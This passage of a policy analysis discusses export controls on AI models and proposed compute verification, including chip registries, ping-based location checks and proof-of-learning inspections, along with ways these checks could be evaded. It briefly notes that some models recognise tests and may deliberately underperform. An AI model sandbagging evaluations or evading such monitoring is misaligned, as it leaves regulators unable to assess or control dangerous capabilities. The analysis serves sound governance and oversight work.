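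Two harder questions remain, and the first is whether a model is "technology" at all. The definition covers only information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to chatbots. The only rule to put model weights on the control list was issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 and never enforced. Even so, weights seem close enough to a blueprint that a court might accept a properly drafted control on them.

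The claim that using a model amounts to receiving it is much weaker. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software or computing power as a service rather than an export, so long as the customer received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the order went out.

The Commerce Department could argue that distillation makes using a model a way of transferring it, and could cite Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with recovering source code from object code, which is also possible but laborious. That possibility does not make object code a deemed export. Distillation also takes a great many exchanges, so it could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but hardly an order that covers a single question.

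Other laws don't solve the problem. The Treasury Department already uses its sanctions powers to bar some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind those powers exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and a Senate vote is still pending, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a version from two Republican and two Democratic senators. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, but it doesn't prove they were right, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

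Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and employs developers who work from Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling seems to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force unless the government is likely to repeat it.

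Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found that basis novel and uncertain. The Review's view looks right for ordinary customers, though the order had a stronger legal basis for covering foreign employees who handled the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a more conventional approach when it restricted rented chips in November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places, or to their subsidiaries. This works because the chips go abroad. Nothing is shipped when foreigners use a model that runs on American servers, so controlling those users probably does need a new law.

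### When the answer itself is controlled

A hosted model's answer goes to the user and may contain information that the law already controls. An American engineer needs a licence to explain a missile guidance system to a foreign customer over the telephone, even though no hardware moves. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the same law applies when a model gives the explanation. The State Department's arms-export rules define "technical data" by what the information is for, such as designing or producing a weapon, and not by who or what wrote it.

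The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers could produce data controlled under the US Munitions List. Working with an expert who had classified items for the State Department, it asked plain questions covering several of the list's categories and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and it has not published the categories, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information would be to a weapons programme. The test still shows that the legal question already matters for models on sale to the public.

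The regulations exempt published information, and much of the information in a model comes from public documents. The exemption may not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into something nobody has published. A private answer to one customer is not a publication, even if anyone can open an account.

If an answer is an export, the exporter is most likely the company that hosts the model, because it decides who gets access and what the model will refuse. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even when a user tricked the model. To comply fully, it would have to classify each answer before sending it. An expert can take hours to classify one document, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a user can lie about. Refusing every question that might touch a controlled subject would block much ordinary work in aerospace,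 electronics and manufacturing.

Rozenshtein suggests that the June order might have rested on this theory, with attack code as the controlled information. The theory would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. A ban on all use also covers recipes and tax advice, so the theory would support a filter on certain answers much better than it supports the order.

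Just Security recommends stricter duties for the most sensitive subjects and more lenient ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models can already supply. That seems sensible, because demanding perfect compliance would mostly drive customers to models not subject to American law.

### Switching off a model and sorting its users

A company that hosts its model can deny access more effectively than any nuclear supplier can. Canada could stop helping India after the 1974 nuclear test, but it could not take back the reactor. Anthropic ended all use of two models within hours, and former users kept only the answers they had already received.

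Denying a model to only some people is much harder. An internet address suggests where a user is but doesn't show their citizenship, and the order covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so the provider sees a business account and not the person behind it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to the models. The law firm Steptoe wrote in *The Weekly Inference* that global firms might have to assign AI tools to staff by citizenship instead of by job.

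Providers could collect users' passport details in advance. That would make a later order easier to target, but it would burden hundreds of millions of honest users and create a valuable store of personal data. It also would not stop an American from passing answers to a friend abroad.

Nationality was a poor guide to danger. The order initially shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped to fix the bypass, until the letter of 26 June restored their access. The same letter restored Mythos 5 to organisations that the government already knew, which are far easier to screen than the general public. The dispute over Fable 5 ended with a better filter, which applies to Americans and foreigners alike. Anthropic trained it with the government's help and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming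 requests.

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on intangible goods, such as software and data, than on physical ones. The encryption controls of the 1990s support this, as does the difficulty of recalling published weights. Hosted access is a partial exception. Encryption software was hard to control because users had their own copies, but nobody outside Anthropic and its hosting partners needed a copy of Fable 5 to use it. The June order lasted only 18 days, but not because the models leaked. It cut off far more people than it targeted, and attackers could get the abilities described in Amazon's report elsewhere.

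A sudden shutdown also gives foreign customers a reason to doubt the reliability of American services. China says that online access to a model is not an export, and BIS read its own rules in much the same way until June. A business in Brazil or Indonesia might see China's position as a reason to choose a Chinese provider, although Beijing could find other legal grounds to cut off its access.

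## Control lists and capabilities nobody planned

The June 2026 order named two models that were already on sale. With export controls, a government usually publishes a control list first, and exporters check their products against it before shipping. An entry for AI therefore has to describe a dangerous model before anyone has trained it.

### What a list entry takes for granted

The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest rules to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its founders took 500 kilograms as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that matters strategically even in a small region.

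The entry works for three reasons. A rocket's range and payload follow from the engine, fuel load and structure that its engineers choose. The two numbers are a good guide to danger, since a rocket must be able to lift a warhead to deliver it. Outsiders can also check them by measuring the fuel tanks or tracking a test flight.

Owners can modify a rocket after buying it. Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Soviet-made Scud missiles in the 1980s by shrinking the warhead and adding fuel. The regime accounts for this by making exporters judge a rocket by the range it could reach if its owner traded payload for distance. Exporters can calculate that range because the same physics governs the modified rocket.

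Even this entry has errors. A biological weapon can weigh far less than 500 kilograms, so in 1993 the members added weaker controls on rockets that reach 300 kilometres with any payload. Large reconnaissance drones can meet both limits although they are slow and easy to shoot down, and in 2020 the United States began treating the slower ones more leniently. But officials could correct these errors one at a time because there were so few.

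Control lists are based on the assumption that an item's danger follows from its specifications. An AI developer also chooses specifications, such as the number of weights, the training data and the compute. Scaling laws relate these choices to how well the model will predict text, but nobody has an equation that relates text prediction to the ability to break into a hospital's network.

### Sudden, unpredictable or unintended

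People who call a model's abilities emergent may mean that they appear suddenly as models grow, that nobody can predict them, or that nobody intended them. Any of these can be true without the others.

The debate began over abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a simple arithmetic test, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then accuracy jumped.

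Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92 percent of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests used one of two measures that give no credit for a near miss. If an answer has *n* parts, the model gets each part right with probability *p*, and all of them must be right, then

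chance of a correct answer = pⁿ

A steady improvement in *p* can then look like a sudden jump. The table applies the formula to an attack that works only if 20 steps in a row succeed.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that the underlying skill may grow smoothly. But an attacker needs the whole attack to work, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for security. Their argument is more useful for forecasting, because someone who measured each step separately might have predicted the jump in that score.

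Developers have had some success predicting a model's capabilities from smaller models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI's 2023 technical report also gave a counterexample, a reasoning test on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 did very well.

Later evidence is mixed in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a steady trend in general ability, with the length of software tasks that models could complete doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at individual tasks and found that performance followed a predictable curve in only 39 percent of the cases reviewed. Small changes to an experiment could also change the shape of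 the curve.

Developers are still surprised by their own models. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training, the stage after initial training. Z.ai chose the data and could test the model as it trained, while an official writing a control-list entry a year or two earlier has much less information.

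The best-known example of an unintended ability is the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's documents, similarly concludes that the company mostly made the model smarter and better at coding, and the dangerous skills were a by-product.

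Both accounts rest on Anthropic's own description, which outsiders can't check because they can't inspect the training data. The description is plausible, though, because a model that learns to find and repair faults in code is learning much of what an attacker needs. Even if the hacking ability was unintended, anyone who expected better coding could have expected better hacking, if not how much or when. Developers apparently can't improve a model's coding without also improving its hacking a good deal.

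Control lists could handle capabilities that appear suddenly if they appeared at a predictable scale. If hacking ability always appeared at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, officials could set the limit just below that. When they can't predict where a capability will appear, they don't know what limit to set. They could instead define controlled models by the designer's purpose, as the nuclear lists do with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making weapons material. But an entry for models specially designed to attack computers would have missed Mythos Preview, whose designers had no such purpose.

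### Abilities that change after classification

Even an accurate classification can go out of date. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests such as writing attack code. When Fable 5's filters detect cyber work, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so customers get roughly the older model's ability. The same weights and training compute thus gave two quite different products. An export of the weights can safely be classified only at Mythos 5's level, because the recipient can leave out the filters.

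A buyer can also increase a model's abilities by training it further, or by connecting it to tools that let it run a program, read the error message and try again. The missile regime handles modification by calculating what the modified rocket could do. An AI regulator would have to estimate what a model could do after any further training and with any set of tools, including tools that don't exist yet.

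### The American entry

The United States added an entry for model weights to its export control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to send their weights anywhere in the world. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the entry was meant to ensure that the weights of the most advanced American models were stored abroad only under stringent security.

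Officials chose compute because they considered it a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, as Perkins Coie explains. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an auditor can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. The entry therefore resembles the missile limit in that the designer chooses the parameter and an outsider can measure it.

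The parameter is a much weaker guide to danger. The rule's example of a threat was a model, trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, that could give non-experts instructions for making a weapon and help when something went wrong. Such specialised models can be small. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the export entry had no lower threshold for them. A fixed limit also misses more threats over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

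The entry was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration set the rule aside in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying.

### China's draft

China proposed a longer list on 16 October 2026. Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), a joint notice from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry, would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

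MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025) describes the catalogue's three levels of control. Prohibited technologies cannot be exported, restricted ones need a licence, and unlisted ones can be exported freely once the parties register the contract. The draft would prohibit 14 of the new technologies and restrict 26.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. The following summary of the entries for models, agents and cyber tools also draws on EconoTimes and on ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

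| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or with at least 2 trillion weights, or in the world's top ten on the main public evaluations at the time of export | Restricted |
| Models of any size trained on what China classes as "important data" | Restricted |
| Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class | Prohibited |
| Advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps per task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools | Restricted |
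| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that finds software flaws | Restricted |
| AI that generates or alters malicious code | Prohibited |

Other entries cover the design of AI chips and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 of them.

The compute limit, 10²⁶, is the same as the American one. Chinese officials had access to the American rule. CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a Chinese translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), that includes entry 4E091, and the commerce ministry hosts a copy. The matching limits don't prove copying, since the figure had been familiar since Biden's 2023 order.

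Many large models use only a small part of their weights on each token, so they can reach the limit on weights with less training compute than their size suggests. A model with 2 trillion weights that uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 12 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about 3 percent of the compute limit, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

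The agent thresholds have a different weakness. They depend on software settings, which are easy to change. If the final text applies them to the system as exported, an exporter could ship a system capped at 59 agents and the customer could then raise the cap.

Some of these entries have little to do with danger. A global top-ten rank measures how well a model competes. The same draft covers solar cells, and a July 2025 revision added ways of making battery materials. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" certain cutting-edge technologies. Another analyst in the same article called the AI entries a new measure against proliferation. Both descriptions fit parts of the list. The entries on malicious code and software flaws are the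 closest to nonproliferation. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry told reporters that it wanted to prevent misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

The draft controls would exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, as well as foreign use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A new open-source release would need a licence if the model met one of the thresholds, but the licence would be automatic. A state-media account described the procedure as "immediate reporting and export". As long as Beijing keeps the licences automatic, the draft would therefore work more like a register of open models than a barrier to releasing them.

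### Registration in the meantime

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register before they export a listed technology. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. It also covers exports that have begun but are not complete. Companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use, and expected value.

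On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

News reports called this an approval, but under the announcement, registration only requires a company to supply information. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so this wasn't permission to operate abroad for the first time. Still, the wording of the state-media post suggests that the authorities think a company needs their consent to publish a model.

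Chinese officials have considered going further. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that they had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop open models from leaving the country but isn't doing so now. Events since then fit that reading. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the time, during a comment period that closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have followed by early December.

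The lists may still change. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had already changed some AI entries after companies raised concerns about an earlier draft.

### Three models, two lists

The table shows how both lists would apply to one real model and two invented ones if they were in force as written. It assumes that each model is exported by a company subject to the list being applied.

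| Model | American entry | China's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed translation model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, poor at writing code | Licence needed | Licence needed | False alarm on both |
| GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public | No control | No control | Miss on both |
| A closed hacking specialist with 300 billion weights, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sold privately to a foreign firm | No control | Controlled by the cyber entries | Miss on the American list only |

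The translation model costs its developer some paperwork and delay, which matters less than a miss if officials grant the licence quickly.

GLM-5.3 is the more serious failure. In Anthropic's tests, it completed a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark called ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, it took full control of a program in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was restricted to selected organisations, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. Since both lists exempt published models, they can affect such a model only by covering its publication. The American entry didn't cover publication, and China's would cover it through an automatic licence.

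Because China's cyber entries name a use, they cover the small specialist hacking model that both size limits would miss. They are easy to apply here because the seller advertises what the model is for. A general coding model with the same skill is harder to classify. If the entries cover only models intended for hacking, they exclude a model like Mythos Preview, but if they cover any model with the ability, they could prohibit the export of every model good enough at programming to write malicious code, which by now includes the leading open-weight ones.

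### How the 2013 wording caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement faced this problem before AI was involved. In 2013 its members added an entry on "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

The members defined intrusion software by what it does, which is to avoid a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then either take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. They left the software itself uncontrolled to spare people who merely had it on their machines. Instead, they listed the products used to create, deliver and command it, and the technology for developing it.

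The reference to technology caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain to that company how an attacker could use it. The explanation is also information for developing intrusion software, so sending it abroad could need a licence. The American version, which the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, would have required licences for every destination except Canada. Security companies protested, and the department abandoned the draft. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty, although the contest existed to get flaws reported and fixed.

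In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The United States adopted its version in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry.

The drafters had tried to protect defenders, but the controls still restricted their work, because a functional description of attack software also describes the software and knowledge used to test defences. The fix was an exemption based on why people were sharing the information. That works reasonably well for an email between a researcher and a manufacturer. A model's weights have no single purpose that could qualify for such an exemption, since the recipient can use them to find flaws for attack or defence. China's proposed restriction on AI that finds software flaws could also restrict defenders, unless the final text accommodates them.

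### Other ways to draw the line

A government could use a catch-all control, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, instead of describing each ability it wants to control. This suits abilities that nobody planned, because officials can wait until they see one. But they have to learn of it first, and by then people may be using the model or may have downloaded it. Developers also can't tell in advance what will trigger the control. A catch-all is a useful backstop for closed models, but it is nearly useless once a model has been openly released.

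China's top-ten criterion is a relative limit. It needs no revision as models improve, and falling compute requirements don't weaken it. But a model's rank depends on its competitors. Suppose a model is eighth in October, and three better ones come out before its developer ships the weights in January. It is now eleventh and, unless it meets another threshold, needs no licence, though it can do everything it could do in October. If the tenth-best model in the world is good enough for a terrorist, the eleventh probably is too. A relative limit therefore makes little sense for keeping a particular ability away from a small group, though it makes sense for protecting a commercial or military lead.

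Rank is also hard to plan around, because a company knows its compute budget before training starts but not how its rivals will score on the day of export. Evaluations also rank models differently, so whether a model is in the "top ten" may depend on which evaluations the ministry counts as mainstream.

The remaining option is to test what a model can do and base the limit on the result. An entry could cover any model that completes more than a stated share of attacks on an agreed benchmark, with its safeguards removed and a fixed budget for each attempt. This measures the dangerous ability directly instead of inferring it from the model's specifications. It would apply the same standard to a small specialized model and a large general one, and it would not cover the translation model.

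Choosing the limit is still difficult. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 percent of its ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 percent, so a limit of 13 percent would put Mythos Preview under control but not GLM-5.3. But even if every attempt were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points between two equally able models, so the test can't reliably tell these two apart. More attempts would reduce the uncertainty, and a regulator could set the limit well below the success rate it considers dangerous.

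A test can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot conclusively show that the model lacks one. Better prompts, more computing time or further training may bring out an ability the test missed, and some models recognise tests and may deliberately underperform.

Testing every model would be expensive, so it makes sense to use training compute as a filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend this in *Training Compute Thresholds*: a large training run should bring closer scrutiny, and the results should determine what the developer must do. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, but allows its developer to argue otherwise. This filter would miss small specialized models unless regulators set lower thresholds for models trained on sensitive data, as Biden's order did for biological data.

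Tests also have to come before publication. Some Chinese developers already offer a model online before they release its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, and uploaded the weights 11 days later. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. A regulator could make such a delay compulsory and use it for testing. If the model failed, the developer could still withhold the weights.

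## Safeguards: counting chips instead of uranium

A regulator can test a model before release only if somebody admits to having trained it. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with hidden stocks of uranium and plutonium, so they compare what a country declares with what they can measure. Several researchers want to check declared stocks of AI chips in the same way.

### How the IAEA keeps count

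A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. Each plant divides its operations into "material balance areas", where it can measure everything that goes in or out. From time to time the operator measures the whole stock and calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At plants that handle powders and liquids, the result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors take their own measurements and test whether error could explain the difference. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore supplements the accounts with seals on containers, cameras, and radiation detectors that run unattended and can send data to its headquarters in Vienna.

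The IAEA (2022) sets the significant quantity, which allows for losses in processing, at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These are planning figures rather than physical minimums, as the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time for governments to react. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA's timeliness goals determine how often it inspects. The table compares the traditional goals with the agency's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

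| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the goal allows detection to come weeks after the parts are ready, so even nuclear safeguards don't guarantee a warning.

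Accounts and seals cover only the material a state has declared. After Iraq's hidden programme came to light in 1991, the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, that led to the Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol must declare more, including their uranium mines, and let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across can reveal past enrichment there.

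### Registries, location checks and reports

The AI equivalent of a declared inventory is a chip registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that would record who has each advanced chip, from the factory onwards. It would be part of a "pause button" that could stop dangerous training runs everywhere. Registering new chips looks practical, since a few factories make nearly all of them. Older chips are harder to register because they first have to be found. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) warned that governments might be unable even to locate many of the hundreds of thousands already sold, and smugglers have moved a great many since.

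A registry entry goes out of date when somebody moves the chip, so inspectors would need a way to check locations. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET described the options to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He and two colleagues compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

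In a ping check, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only it can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, can't answer a Singapore server in under 26 milliseconds. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a software-only version as feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central registry.

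Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. According to the article, real-time tracking is also not feasible at scale. CSET's findings count against the claim about feasibility, but the problem of identifying users remains.

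The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to have some way to detect diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia, a member of the association, did not comment. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in.

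The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms. Rehman points out that the version a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random, which could give owners time to move chips before auditors arrive (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the IAEA makes random inspections at short notice for the same reason. Senators are considering adding the bill to the annual defence package. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including chip measures in the package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

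Governments have also asked developers to report large training runs. The United States dropped its requirement when it revoked the 2023 order, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission when training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. These reports rely mostly on the developer's own figures, like a nuclear declaration that inspectors have not yet checked.

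### Checking a training run against its traces

Shavit's scheme would let an inspector check those reports. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in memory. Because that piece changes constantly, it can serve as a fingerprint of the run.

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the piece of the weights it holds. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would change if anyone altered it.
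2. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching transcript, and the two sides check that this training would really have produced those weights.
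5. The inspector checks whether the run described in the transcript broke a rule, for example by using too much compute.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit builds on a method called proof of learning, in which the verifier repeats selected parts of the run and compares the results. Small differences between runs are normal, so the test has to tolerate them while still detecting forgeries.

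Nvidia once used similar built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, so the mechanism is possible, but miners later got around it. Shavit expects a government to try to get around such controls too. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so the scheme relies on inspectors being able to see the damage afterwards.

The measures were at very different stages in early December 2026.

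| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | In force in the European Union |
| Visits to data centres | Exist as occasional American export checks, but no treaty provides for them |
| Location software | In early use at some data centres, with no general legal requirement |
| Proof of learning | Research prototypes, tested on small models |
| Global chip registry | Idea |
| Weight snapshots for inspectors | Idea, worked out on paper |

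### A significant quantity of computing

An inspectorate for chips would need its own significant quantity, the number of chips that could train a model above an agreed limit. That number is

chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

At an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rate used earlier for one H100, a run that reaches a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days or 7,900 chips for a year. Because the number of chips depends on the length of the run, the better unit is the chip-day, one chip working for one day. The limit equals about 2.9 million chip-days.

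| Change from the original assumptions | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|
| None | 32,000 |
| Chips four times as fast, about the average of Nvidia's 2026 output | 8,000 |
| Methods nine times as efficient, after two years of tripling | 3,600 |
| Both of these | 900 |
| Ten sites, losing a fifth of their speed to slow links | 40,000, or 4,000 at each site |

The agency could correct for faster chips by counting operations, since each chip's speed is known. Better methods would be harder to correct for, because developers may keep them secret. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. That seems workable, though inspectors would have more data centres to visit after each cut.

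The number also determines how many chips inspectors must check. Suppose the world has 10 million chips and a forbidden run leaves snapshots on 32,000 of them. The chance that an inspector who checks *n* random chips finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0032)ⁿ

which reaches 90 percent at about 720 chips. If the run needs only 900 chips, the inspector has to check about 26,000.

Snapshots taken before a training run crosses the limit can't prove a violation, so Shavit promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit. For a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding a violation within 30 days. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world probably has more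 than 10 million advanced chips by now, and the workload grows in proportion, but it still looks manageable.

Timely detection is the harder problem. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has the rated speed of more than a million H100s. If its owner devoted the whole site to one training run and the chips worked at the rate assumed here, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. Monthly inspections could discover such a run only after the model was finished. For the largest sites, a regime would need continuous monitoring or approval before training starts.

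### One data centre, two uses

Chips are easy to count, but proving what they did is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, although inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which resembles a material balance. A data centre records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the records, and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. This works well at small sites. Ten thousand H100s provide only 900,000 chip-days in 90 days, less than a third of what the run needs. Colossus 2 provides about 104 million, so a gap of under 3 percent in its accounts could hide the whole run, a weakness it shares with large reprocessing plants.

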